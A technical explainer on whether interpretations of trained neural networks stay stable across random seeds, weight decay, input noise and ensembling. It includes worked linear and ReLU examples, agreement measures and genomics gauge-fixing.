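# Whether interpretations of trained neural networks are stable across regularisation and retraining

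## What it means for an interpretation to be stable, and to be true of the data

An interpretation of a machine-learning model describes what the fitted model uses or computes. It might rank the inputs by importance, or describe what a unit deep inside the model responds to. Biologists use interpretations to look for disease genes, and banks use them to explain loan refusals to applicants. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) defines the field broadly, to include insights into the data, the learned model and the model's output. An interpretation can be right about the model but wrong about the data, and retraining the model is one way to check for this.

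Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained two neural networks to label texts as positive or negative in sentiment. The networks had the same design and settings and differed only in the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. Both labelled a test sentence correctly and with high confidence, but the words with the largest attention weights, a common guide to what such a network uses, were completely different in the two. The answer to which words made the sentence positive therefore depended on the seed. Balfaqih and Arief (2026), in *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, found the same problem in small networks that predict whether medical supplies travel by air or by surface.

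### Networks, training runs and cross-validation

A neural network is a function $f_\theta$ that turns an input $x$, a list of numbers called features, into a prediction. It works in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer before and passes them through a simple nonlinear function; $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Training means choosing $\theta$. A loss $L(\theta)$ measures how far the predictions on the training data fall from the correct answers, and gradient descent lowers it in many small steps,

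$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\nabla L$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest.

The descent starts from small random weights. The procedure usually shuffles the training examples, and it may switch off random units at each step (dropout). The random seed determines all these random choices. A training run is one complete fit, determined by its data, settings and seed. A network's loss generally has many low points, so runs with different seeds can end at different ones. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, found that a new seed, or even just a new order of the same training examples, could change a network's interpretations.

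Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step:

$$\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta).$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of weight decay. Under plain gradient descent, weight decay is equivalent to adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, because the gradient of that penalty is $\lambda\theta$. It is therefore also called L2 regularisation, where regularisation means any pressure towards simpler or smoother fits. The two differ under optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained without weight decay or dropout in case either narrowed the variety of interpretations they wanted to study, but they did not report testing whether either does.

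Training with input noise replaces each $x$ with $x+\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ each time the example is used. The correct answer stays the same, so the network has to give nearly the same output for inputs close to $x$. SmoothGrad, an interpretation method that is easily confused with this, adds noise only after training. It averages the trained network's attributions over noisy copies of an input and does not change the weights.

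An ensemble combines several separately trained models, usually by averaging their outputs: $\bar f(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m f_m(x)$. One can also average the members' interpretations. When the interpretation is the gradient of the output, this gives the same result as interpreting the averaged model, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients. The two results can differ when the interpretation is a ranked list.

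K-fold cross-validation estimates how well a training procedure predicts data not used for training. The analyst splits the data into K equal parts, often five or ten, trains K times with a different part left out each time, measures the error on that part, and averages the K errors. To choose a setting such as $\lambda$ or $\sigma$, the analyst repeats this for every candidate value and keeps the one with the lowest average error. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, add that such a search needs a second, outer round of splitting to keep it from biasing the final error estimate. Interpretations play no part in the score. One could compare the interpretations of the K models fitted for each setting, but those models differ in their training data as well as their chance elements.

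### Attributions, and readings of a network's insides

An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to a model's output. Local attributions concern one prediction; global ones, often averages of local ones, concern the model as a whole. Four methods recur in the literature:

- The input gradient is the derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$, the change in the output per small change in feature $i$.
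- Integrated gradients start from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, average the gradient along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and multiply by $x_i-x'_i$. The scores add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.
- SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain. Features join one at a time, and each receives the average change in the model's expected output at the moment it joins, taken over all possible orders.
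- LIME perturbs the input many times, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple linear model to them with the nearest perturbations counting most. The coefficients of that linear model are the scores.

All four depend only on the function the network computes, not on how its weights are arranged. The other family of interpretations is based directly on the weights or internal features. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. Unit 7 in one run may therefore correspond to unit 52 in the next, so researchers have to match the units before comparing runs.

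*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) describes a language model's internal features using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the model's internal activity as sums of a few recurring patterns. The researchers retrained the autoencoder with new seeds, paired the features one-to-one by similarity of direction, and counted a pair as matched if its cosine similarity was above 0.7. The language model stayed fixed, so any disagreement in such a test comes from the interpreting tool. LIME and most SHAP estimates can vary for the same reason, because they rely on random samples. Balfaqih and Arief guarded against this by checking their SHAP code against the exact values, which have a closed formula for a linear model.

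Even full access to a single network may not be enough to single out one interpretation of it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a small network trained on XOR, the function that returns 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both in the network.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

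| Property | What has to agree |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | an interpretation and what the model itself computes |
| Recovery | an interpretation and structure known to be in the data |
| Retraining stability | interpretations of models trained again with a new seed, new settings or resampled data |
| Input robustness | one model's interpretations of slightly different inputs |

Published work uses these terms more loosely. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (Gan, Zikry and Allen, 2025), for example, uses "reliability" to mean recovery. The properties also differ in how hard they are to check. Faithfulness can be checked with a deletion test, which overwrites the highest-ranked features with uninformative values and measures whether the predictions change more than they do after random deletions. Checking stability under retraining takes only computing time. Recovery is the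 hardest to check because the true answer is rarely available outside simulations.

Whether an interpretation should be true to the model or true to the data depends on its use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, contrast a refused loan applicant with a biologist who studies cancer drugs. The applicant needs to know what the bank's model responds to, while the biologist uses a model only to learn about genes. SHAP has a version for each purpose, and the two differ in how they fill in the features left out of the subset being evaluated. The version suited to the applicant breaks the correlations between features and credits only those the model uses. The version suited to the biologist keeps the correlations, and in a model of mortality it gave credit to body mass index, which was not among the model's inputs.

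An interpretation can be faithful and still unstable. Suppose a dataset records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, rescaled so that $x_1=x_2$, and the target $y$ equals that shared value. A linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ predicts perfectly whenever $w_1+w_2=1$. Because the two inputs are identical, gradient descent changes both weights by equal amounts, so the difference between their random initial values remains. Training may therefore end at (0.6, 0.4) with one seed and (0.4, 0.6) with another. The input gradient equals each model's weights exactly, so it is faithful to both models, but it ranks the inputs in opposite orders. It also has perfect input robustness, since a linear model's gradient is the same at every input, so a test that only perturbs inputs would not detect the instability across seeds.

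The freight networks are a less artificial example. Attributions passed the deletion test for every model that Balfaqih and Arief trained, yet a small network's top five features overlapped little between runs, with an average Jaccard index (defined below) of 0.38. Changing the seed also changed the split between training and test data, which may explain some of the variation.

Misleading interpretations are harder to spot when they are stable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example. Let $X_1=Y-X_2$, where $X_2$ is independent of the target $Y$. The best linear model is $X_1+X_2$, which cancels $X_2$ and returns $Y$ exactly. This is the only solution, so every successful run arrives at weights (1, 1). $X_2$ therefore receives as much weight as $X_1$, although $X_2$ alone is useless for predicting $Y$. Statisticians call such a feature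 a suppressor. The paper's medical example is a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may still need age to correct for how blood pressure normally varies over a lifetime.

That interpretation is faithful to the model, and a deletion test would confirm it, because predictions get worse without $X_2$. It is also defensible as an account of the data, since $X_2$ carries information about $Y$ once $X_1$ is known. But it misleads readers who take importance to mean association with the target, and Haufe and colleagues argue that the usual purposes of attribution, including scientific discovery, rely on that reading. Anyone who claims that an interpretation recovers structure therefore has to say which structure. Watson and colleagues describe another case, in which pneumonia models for chest X-rays relied on a metal token that showed which hospital had taken the image. Some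 hospitals had more pneumonia than others, so the association was real in the training data, although it had nothing to do with lungs.

*Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), a study of how people judge the authenticity of images, reports that architectures with good internal consistency produced different attribution maps for the same images. Perhaps each architecture picks up part of the evidence, but consistency within one architecture does not show that its map is complete.

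Gan and colleagues therefore treat stability as a prerequisite for trust but do not call it proof. That seems right, although a single run may recover the truth while the others miss it, and nobody could tell which run that was. Disagreement between runs can also be informative. In the temperature example, it shows that the data cannot separate the two inputs.

### Measuring agreement

For two attribution vectors $a$ and $b$, cosine similarity is $a\cdot b/(\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert)$. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite, and it ignores overall size. Spearman's rank correlation discards the scores and compares positions. With $n$ features, no ties, and $d_i$ the difference between the two ranks of feature $i$,

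$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Many users look only at the head of the list. Top-k overlap is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked features that two interpretations have in common, $|A\cap B|/k$. The Jaccard index divides the same count by the number of distinct features in either list, $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$. Suppose two runs of a credit model give these top fives:

- Run 1: income, age, debt, savings, rent
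- Run 2: debt, income, job tenure, age, postcode

Three features appear in both lists, so the overlap is 3/5 = 0.6. The lists contain seven distinct features, so the Jaccard index is 3/7, about 0.43. For lists of equal length, an overlap of $o$ always gives a Jaccard index of $o/(2-o)$, but a reader who mistakes one measure for the other will misjudge how much the lists disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, also define a stricter measure, rank agreement, which counts a shared feature only if it holds the same position in both lists, and which is zero here. They designed these measures to compare different attribution methods on one model, but the same formulas apply to comparisons across retrained models.

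Stability measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. Two random top fives from 47 features would share about 11% of their features on average, whereas two top fives from seven features must share at least three of the five. The choice of measure can also reverse a conclusion. In the freight data, a linear model had the most stable ranking of all 47 features, but ensembles of decision trees had the most stable top fives. The ensembles' full rankings were less stable because the many features with almost no importance changed places at random.

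Watson and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the attributions of two runs, and score the runs as fully consistent if it does no better than chance. This test is severe because a tiny but systematic difference makes two sets of attributions perfectly separable, even when every top-k list is the same.

### Many models, equally good

A class of models often contains many different descriptions of the data with about the same minimum error. Breiman (2001) called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which four witnesses give very different accounts of one incident. For example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables from 30 for a linear regression, and generally many of them come within 1% of the lowest error. Breiman gave three such equations, and only one variable appeared in more than one of them. He also refitted a small neural network from 100 random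 starts and got 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error. He suggested averaging over the competing models as one possible remedy.

More recent work speaks of a Rashomon set, which *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance $\epsilon$ of the best observed loss:

$$R_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal F : L(f)\le(1+\epsilon)\,L_{\text{best}}\}.$$

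*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) says that for a wide variety of datasets, many very different models perform similarly. The practical danger is selective reporting. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (2026) coins the term "explanation hackability" for the freedom to pick whichever model supports a preferred account of what matters, without losing accuracy.

Underspecification is the same idea applied to a training procedure. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data. If held-out error is the only check, the procedure returns an arbitrary one of these predictors, even when one has captured the right structure. Ley and colleagues study a narrower group, the models that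 one procedure yields when only the seed changes.

D'Amour and colleagues also separate two ways a predictor can go wrong. A shortcut may improve performance on the training data, in which case identically trained networks should all share the defect. Or the shortcut may fit the training data no better than other solutions do, in which case the defect varies from seed to seed. Retraining exposes the second kind of failure, but the first passes every test of retraining stability, and finding it takes outside knowledge or data from another hospital.

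## What theory predicts for weight decay, input noise and averaging

Networks trained with different seeds can differ wherever the data don't determine their weights. Weight decay, input noise and averaging can all reduce these differences, and in a small enough model one can work out exactly the solution each one produces.

### Two identical inputs

The temperature example needs only new numbers. Let two inputs be exact copies, $x_1=x_2=x$, scaled so that $x^2$ averages 1, and let the target be $y=2x$. Half the mean squared error of a linear model $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ is then

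$$L=\tfrac12\,(2-w_1-w_2)^2,$$

which is zero for every pair of weights that sums to 2. Gradient descent again preserves the starting difference between the weights. A run that starts at (0.9, −0.5) adds 0.8 to each weight and ends at (1.7, 0.3). A run that starts at (−0.6, 0.8) adds 0.9 to each and ends at (0.3, 1.7). Both models predict perfectly, but the cosine similarity of their weights is only 0.34.

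Now add an L2 penalty, $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2)$. At the minimum both derivatives are zero, so $2-w_1-w_2=\lambda w_1=\lambda w_2$. The weights must be equal, and

$$w_1=w_2=\frac{2}{2+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ this is about 0.95 for each weight, whatever the start.

Training can take much longer to reach that answer than to fit the data. Each step multiplies the difference between the weights by $1-\eta\lambda$ and the error in their sum by the much smaller factor $1-\eta(2+\lambda)$. With $\eta=\lambda=0.1$, the sum is almost exactly right after 30 steps, but the run that started at (0.9, −0.5) has reached only (1.47, 0.43). After 500 steps it is at about (0.96, 0.95). Someone who stops training when the loss levels off may therefore see little of the stability that the penalty would eventually bring. The weight that starts larger also stays larger, so the ranking still depends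 on the seed unless the analyst treats very small gaps as ties.

Input noise leads to the same place by a different route. Add independent noise of variance $\lambda$ to each input and leave the target alone. The noise contributes $w_1\varepsilon_1+w_2\varepsilon_2$ to the prediction, which has variance $\lambda(w_1^2+w_2^2)$, so the expected loss is

$$\tfrac12(2-w_1-w_2)^2+\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1^2+w_2^2).$$

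This is the L2 objective, with the same solution, provided the noise is independent for each copy of $x$. Adding noise to $x$ before copying it changes the extra term to $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(w_1+w_2)^2$, which shrinks the sum of the weights and leaves their difference unchanged.

Averaging the two unregularised runs gives (1, 1). The sum is still 2, so the averaged model predicts perfectly, whereas the penalised model predicts slightly too small a value. The two starting differences cancel exactly only because they are opposite, 1.4 and −1.4. A third run ending at (1.2, 0.8) would move the average to about (1.07, 0.93).

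None of these calculations depends on where the target comes from. Suppose the inputs are the activity levels of two genes that always switch on together, and only the first affects the outcome, so the causal weights are (2, 0). Decay, noise and averaging all give the genes equal weights, which is a stable answer but wrong about the cause. The unstable run that ended at (1.7, 0.3) is closer to the causal weights, but nothing in the data favours it over (0.3, 1.7).

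The equal split depends on the inputs' units. If the second input measures the same quantity as the first but its numbers are three times as large, a small L2 penalty assigns it 90% of the prediction and the first input 10%, because the second input can make the same contribution with a smaller weight. Input noise of equal variance has the same effect, because it is smaller relative to the larger numbers. Putting all inputs on a common scale restores the equal split, but that is the analyst's choice and adds no evidence about the genes.

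Held-out prediction doesn't help here either. With noise-free targets and test inputs, the mean squared error of the penalised model is $4\lambda^2/(2+\lambda)^2$. This error is zero at $\lambda=0$ and about 0.009 at $\lambda=0.1$, against a mean squared target of 4. Cross-validation would therefore select, by a small margin, $\lambda=0$, the only value at which the interpretation depends on the seed. Noisy targets and few examples can shift the best $\lambda$ above zero, but only because shrinkage then improves prediction.

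### Input noise as a penalty on the gradient

For a linear model the equivalence between noise and a penalty is exact. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, worked out the corresponding result for nonlinear networks when the noise is small. Take a network $f$ with one output, and noise $\varepsilon$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, independent across inputs. A second-order Taylor expansion gives

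$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)+\tfrac12\,\varepsilon^{\top}H(x)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\nabla f$ is the input gradient and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the inputs. Subtract the target $y$, square, and average over the noise. The terms linear in $\varepsilon$ average to zero, which leaves

$$\mathbb E_\varepsilon\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]\approx (f(x)-y)^2+\sigma^2\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2+\sigma^2\,(f(x)-y)\,\operatorname{tr}H(x).$$

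Noise therefore adds $\sigma^2$ times the squared input gradient, plus a residual term that multiplies the prediction error by the total curvature, $\operatorname{tr}H$. (Bishop's printed version has an extra factor of one half on the residual term, which makes no difference to his argument.)

The residual term can be negative, so a training procedure that minimised the right-hand side directly might have no lowest value to reach. Bishop showed that the term drops out at the minimum. Averaged over the targets that occur at a given $x$, it becomes $\sigma^2\,(f(x)-\mathbb E[y\mid x])\operatorname{tr}H(x)$. The best function differs from $\mathbb E[y\mid x]$ only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so the whole term is of order $\sigma^4$. Individual errors $f(x)-y$ may be large as long as they average out at each $x$, which requires plenty of data and a network flexible enough to represent the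 conditional average. If the network is too small to fit the trend, a systematic error remains, and so does the residual term. The term is also zero wherever the network is linear in its inputs, as in the example of the copies.

The expansion fails when the noise is larger. *Adding noise to the input of a model* (Rifai, Glorot and colleagues, 2011) derives its higher-order terms and studies the effect of penalising the second derivatives as well. *An Equivalence between Sigmoidal Gain Scaling and Training* (Reed, Marks and Oh, 1992) describes the effect of noise without assuming the noise is small. The network in effect learns the original target blurred by the noise distribution. If the inputs are spread evenly and the target is $\sin(kx)$, Gaussian noise multiplies the wave's height by $e^{-k^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $\sigma=0.5$, a slow wave with $k=1$ keeps 88% of its height, and a fast one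 with $k=6$ keeps about 1%. Networks retrained with that much noise could give very similar outputs and all miss the fast wave, because smoothing removes fine detail that is real structure in the data as well as detail that is an accident of one run.

The penalty also depends on the loss function. For a classifier with output probability $p$ trained on cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, Bishop obtains a penalty proportional to $\lVert\nabla p\rVert^2/(p(1-p))$. Attribution methods often use the gradient of the logit $a$, the score before the network converts it into a probability. In terms of the logit, the penalty is proportional to $p(1-p)\lVert\nabla a\rVert^2$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an undecided prediction and about 0.01 for one made with 99% confidence. Small input noise therefore constrains the logit gradient least where the classifier is most confident, and people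 often want those predictions explained.

Noise can also be added to a network's hidden layers. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) derives the expected penalty when every layer receives noise. This penalty depends on the derivatives of the output with respect to each layer's activations, so it limits how sensitive the output is to internal features as well as to inputs.

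### Why weight decay is a different penalty

In the linear example the weights are the input gradient, so weight decay and input noise penalise the same quantity. Adding a hidden layer separates them. Let both inputs be positive, and let each pass through its own ReLU unit, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

$$f(x)=a_1\max(0,b_1x_1)+a_2\max(0,b_2x_2).$$

If all four weights are positive, the input gradient is $(p_1,p_2)$ with $p_i=a_ib_i$. Halving $a_1$ and doubling $b_1$ keeps the function and its gradient the same but changes the sum of squared weights. *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks* (2026) confirms this invariance numerically for such rescalings, to within rounding error of about $10^{-17}$.

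For a given product $p_i$, the sum of squares is smallest when $a_i=b_i=\sqrt{p_i}$, and the penalty on that pair is then $\lambda p_i$. The total penalty, $\lambda(p_1+p_2)$, depends only on the sum of the products, so weight decay does not determine how that sum is split between the copies. If training starts at $a_1=b_1=0.6$ and $a_2=b_2=0.3$, the products start in the ratio 4 to 1. Gradient descent preserves that ratio, and with $\lambda=0.1$ the run ends at gradients of 1.52 and 0.38, or 0.38 and 1.52 if the starting values are swapped.

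Small input noise of variance $\lambda$ instead adds approximately $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}(p_1^2+p_2^2)$, which has a single minimum at equal gradients. Weight decay recovers the even split if every hidden unit receives both inputs, because the difference between a unit's two incoming weights then shrinks at each step, as it did in the linear model. The network's connections can therefore affect whether weight decay stabilises an attribution, even when the data and the fitted function are the same.

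In practice, weight decay may work through another mechanism. In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) trained image classifiers with several optimisers and traced the improvement in test accuracy from weight decay to different causes.

Many image networks use batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's values over a batch of examples to mean 0 and variance 1. Multiplying all the weights into a normalised layer by a positive constant has no effect on its output, so weight decay cannot restrict what the layer computes, but it does change how fast the layer learns. Only the direction of the weight vector matters, and a gradient step turns a short vector further than a long one. The effective step size is about $\eta/\lVert\theta\rVert^2$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\theta$ is the weight vector. Weight decay keeps the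 vector short, which keeps the effective step size larger. Without decay, the effective step size fell tenfold over the first 50 passes through the data. Larger steps make training noisier, and this noise acts as a regulariser.

The evidence for this mechanism is good. Most of the accuracy gain came from applying decay to the normalised layers, where it should have no effect if it works by constraining the function the network computes. Zhang and colleagues also trained a network without decay and, after each pass through the training data, rescaled its weights to the lengths they had in a network with decay. This almost closed the accuracy gap between the two networks.

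In a normalised version of the two-copy example, two models trained with weight decay can make identical predictions on all the data but have different input gradients. Let $x$ average zero, let one hidden unit compute $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, normalise it, and multiply the result by 2. As long as $w_1+w_2$ is positive, the output is $2x$ whatever the weights are. Changing the weights therefore doesn't change the loss, and decay shrinks both by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same throughout training. After training, with the normalising constant fixed, the input gradient is $2w_i/(w_1+w_2)$. Starting weights of (0.9, −0.5) give a gradient of (4.5, −2.5), and starting weights of (−0.6, 0.8) give (−6, 8). Independent input noise would still favour equal weights here, because they let the least noise through.

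The other two mechanisms concern K-FAC, an optimiser that rescales its steps using an estimate of curvature. In networks without normalisation, Zhang and colleagues found that decay under K-FAC approximately penalises the input-output Jacobian, the matrix of all derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. They proved this for linear networks whose inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. In nonlinear networks they measured the squared size of the Jacobian at the end of training:

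| Network and optimiser | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, ordinary gradient descent | 564 | 142 |
| VGG16, K-FAC | 498 | 51 |
| ResNet32, ordinary gradient descent | 2765 | 1074 |
| ResNet32, K-FAC | 2115 | 64 |

In normalised networks, weight decay helps K-FAC by keeping the weights small. The optimiser adds a constant to its curvature estimate to avoid extreme steps. When the weights are large, this constant is much larger than the estimate, so the curvature information has little effect on the step.

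Smaller derivatives are encouraging, but they do not show that attributions are stable across retraining. Dividing every attribution by ten leaves all rankings and cosine similarities unchanged. Zhang and colleagues also did not compare the gradients of networks trained with different seeds.

In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of weight decay during training on how sharply the loss curves as the weights change. Decay slowed the increase in this curvature in every architecture they tried. In convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, it mainly damped later oscillations. In fully connected networks, strong decay held the curvature well below the expected limit, at about 80 instead of 99.98 in one case. These results concern the stability of a single training run, and two stable runs can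 still produce networks with different interpretations.

### Directions without data

The difference between the weights of two copied inputs is undetermined because no example ever has $x_1\neq x_2$. The same problem arises whenever the data occupy only part of the input space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analysed it for networks with one hidden layer of $m$ ReLU units, of which only the incoming weights are trained. The inputs have $d$ dimensions, and the data never vary in $\ell$ of them. In those $\ell$ directions every example is zero, so the loss gradient is zero and the weights keep their random starting values. With standard starting weights and $k$ units active for a given input, the part of the input gradient that lies in the empty directions is, with high probability, at least

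$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}.$$

When 784-dimensional inputs vary in only 32 of their dimensions and half the units are active, the bound is about 0.49, and more training does not reduce it. This part of the gradient comes from the random initialisation, so there is no reason to expect it to agree between seeds.

Weight decay shrinks the weights in these directions even though the data do not affect them. After $T$ steps it has multiplied the leftover weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$, the same factor as for the difference between the copies. Starting from smaller random weights also makes the leftover weights smaller. In three-layer networks, Melamed and colleagues found that smaller starting weights in the first layer made it harder to change predictions by moving inputs off the data, but had almost no effect on how easily moving inputs within the data changed them.

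DNA is a clear example. Networks usually receive each letter in one-hot form, as four numbers of which one is 1 and the rest are 0, so A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and C is (0, 1, 0, 0). The four numbers always sum to 1, so all possible letters lie on a flat surface, the simplex, and the direction (1, 1, 1, 1) is perpendicular to it. Adding any multiple of $x_A+x_C+x_G+x_T-1$ to the network's output doesn't change its predictions for real sequences, but it adds the same constant to all four components of the gradient at that position.

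Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, remove the arbitrary part by subtracting the average of the four components at each position:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a}=G_{l,a}-\frac14\sum_{a'}G_{l,a'},$$

where $l$ is the position and $a$ the letter. Suppose that two runs give gradients of (0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0) and (0.3, −0.3, −0.3, −0.5) at one position. If the sequence has a C there, its raw score is positive in one run and negative in the other. The averages are 0.3 and −0.2, and subtracting them gives (0.5, −0.1, −0.1, −0.3) in both cases. The runs had always agreed about the effect of replacing one letter with another.

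To test the correction, Majdandzic and colleagues planted known motifs, short patterns that proteins bind, in 20,000 artificial sequences of 200 letters. They trained four network designs 50 times each from different random starts. The correction consistently brought the attributions closer to the planted motifs, both for plain gradients and for three methods built on them, including integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In one design, the gradient pointed more than 60 degrees away from the simplex at about 5–15% of positions, and more than 30 degrees at 20–40%. Larger starting weights made the problem worse, as the theory predicts. The networks had only a very weak L2 penalty, with a strength of $10^{-6}$.

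Real DNA has no planted answer to check against, so the evidence there is weaker. For several datasets, the researchers chose the example sequences partly because the correction produced a convincing picture. They also say that the correction removes only one source of noise. A network can also be erratic along the simplex, where subtracting an average has no effect. In *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) still list both problems and note that rough fitted functions can make gradients unstable even when held-out performance is strong. Computationally mutating each letter and recording the change in prediction avoids the off-simplex problem, because it uses only valid sequences.

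The DNA case differs from the two genes because no experiment can produce a letter that is half A and half C, whereas an experiment that switched on one gene without the other could settle which of them matters. *Gauge fixing for sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the physicists' term "gauge freedoms" for changes to a model's parameters that affect no prediction on any possible sequence. Parameter differences of this kind have no biological meaning even in principle, so removing them loses nothing, but dividing the credit between two genes may hide which one matters.

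When many sets of parameters give the same predictions, a convention is needed to choose among them, and weight decay implicitly supplies one. Martí-Gómez, McCandlish and Kinney (2026), in *Gaugefixer*, give an example with a single position and two letters, A and B. The model has a constant and one weight per letter, and the activity is 0 for A and 2 for B. Every set of parameters of the form $(z,-z,2-z)$ produces these values. A vanishingly small L2 penalty minimises the sum of all three squares, which gives (0.67, −0.67, 1.33). Biologists often prefer letter weights that sum to zero, which gives (1, −1, 1), where the constant is the average activity and the other two numbers are departures from it. Tiny input noise also leads to (1, −1, 1), because it penalises the letter weights but not the constant. All three procedures are repeatable, so repeatability can't be used to decide which numbers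 to report. Posfai and colleagues add that an L2 penalty also changes the predictions unless it is negligibly small, whereas a change of convention alone does not.

Natural images probably lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than pixels, although they have no exact rule like the one for DNA letters. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, generated 1,024-pixel images of handwritten digits from a model with 10 underlying dimensions, so they knew the surface exactly. They measured the length of the gradient's component along the surface as a fraction of its total length. This fraction would be about 0.1 for a random vector. It was 0.31 for an ordinary network with more than 99% test accuracy, so about 90% of the gradient's squared length was perpendicular to the surface. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs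 perturbed to mislead the network, raised the fraction to 0.68.

Good test accuracy does not guarantee that a network's gradients align with the data surface. Bordt and colleagues prove that a classifier with zero test error can have gradients along the surface for almost half the examples and perpendicular to it for almost all the rest. In their digit experiment, alignment improved early in training and then deteriorated as the network fitted the labels more closely. Input noise ought to counter this, because it adds training examples off the surface while keeping their labels unchanged. Majdandzic and colleagues suggest a related form of noise training for DNA, but leave it to future work.

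### What averaging can remove

Averaging works on any difference between runs that is random, whether or not it lies in an empty direction. How much it helps depends on how well single runs agree. Let each run produce a list of attribution scores, standardised to mean 0 and variance 1 across the inputs, and let any two runs have correlation $r$. The variance of the average of $M$ runs combines $M$ variances of 1 and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $r$:

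$$\frac{M+M(M-1)r}{M^2}=\frac{1+(M-1)r}{M}.$$

Now train a separate ensemble of $M$ runs. Every run in one ensemble has covariance $r$ with every run in the other, so the two averages also have covariance $r$. Dividing by their common variance gives the correlation between the ensembles:

$$R_M=\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}.$$

Psychologists use the same expression, the Spearman–Brown formula, to predict how much more reliable a test becomes with more questions. With $r=0.3$ and $M=10$, the agreement rises to $3/3.7$, or about 0.81.

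| Correlation between single runs | 5 runs per ensemble | 10 runs | 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The formula assumes that all pairs of runs are about equally similar. If the runs form two groups with different interpretations, the average is between them and may describe neither. The formula also applies only to correlations between scores, and top-k overlap may rise at a different rate.

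Rankings of near-identical inputs remain a problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, meaning that they carry overlapping information, no ranking based on a single model can be at once faithful to the model, stable across retraining and complete, meaning that it places every input above or below every other. For two such inputs, retraining reverses the order half the time. An ensemble can be stable if it reports a tie, as (1, 1) does for the two copies. But averages over a finite number of runs are almost never exactly equal, and by symmetry either copy is equally likely to rank higher. More runs narrow the gap but don't make its sign more meaningful, so the analyst has to decide which gaps to treat as ties.

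Averaging cannot remove an error that all the runs share. Write the attribution from run $m$ as $t+b+e_m$, where $t$ is the true structure, $b$ is a bias common to every run and $e_m$ is independent noise with mean zero. The average tends to $t+b$ as $M$ grows. If only the first copy causes the target, $t=(2,0)$ and $b=(-1,1)$. Suppose that runs end at (1.7, 0.3) or (0.3, 1.7) with equal probability. The expected squared distance from the truth, summed over the two weights, is then

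$$2+\frac{0.98}{M}.$$

A single run has an expected error of 2.98, ten runs have 2.10, and a thousand have 2.001.

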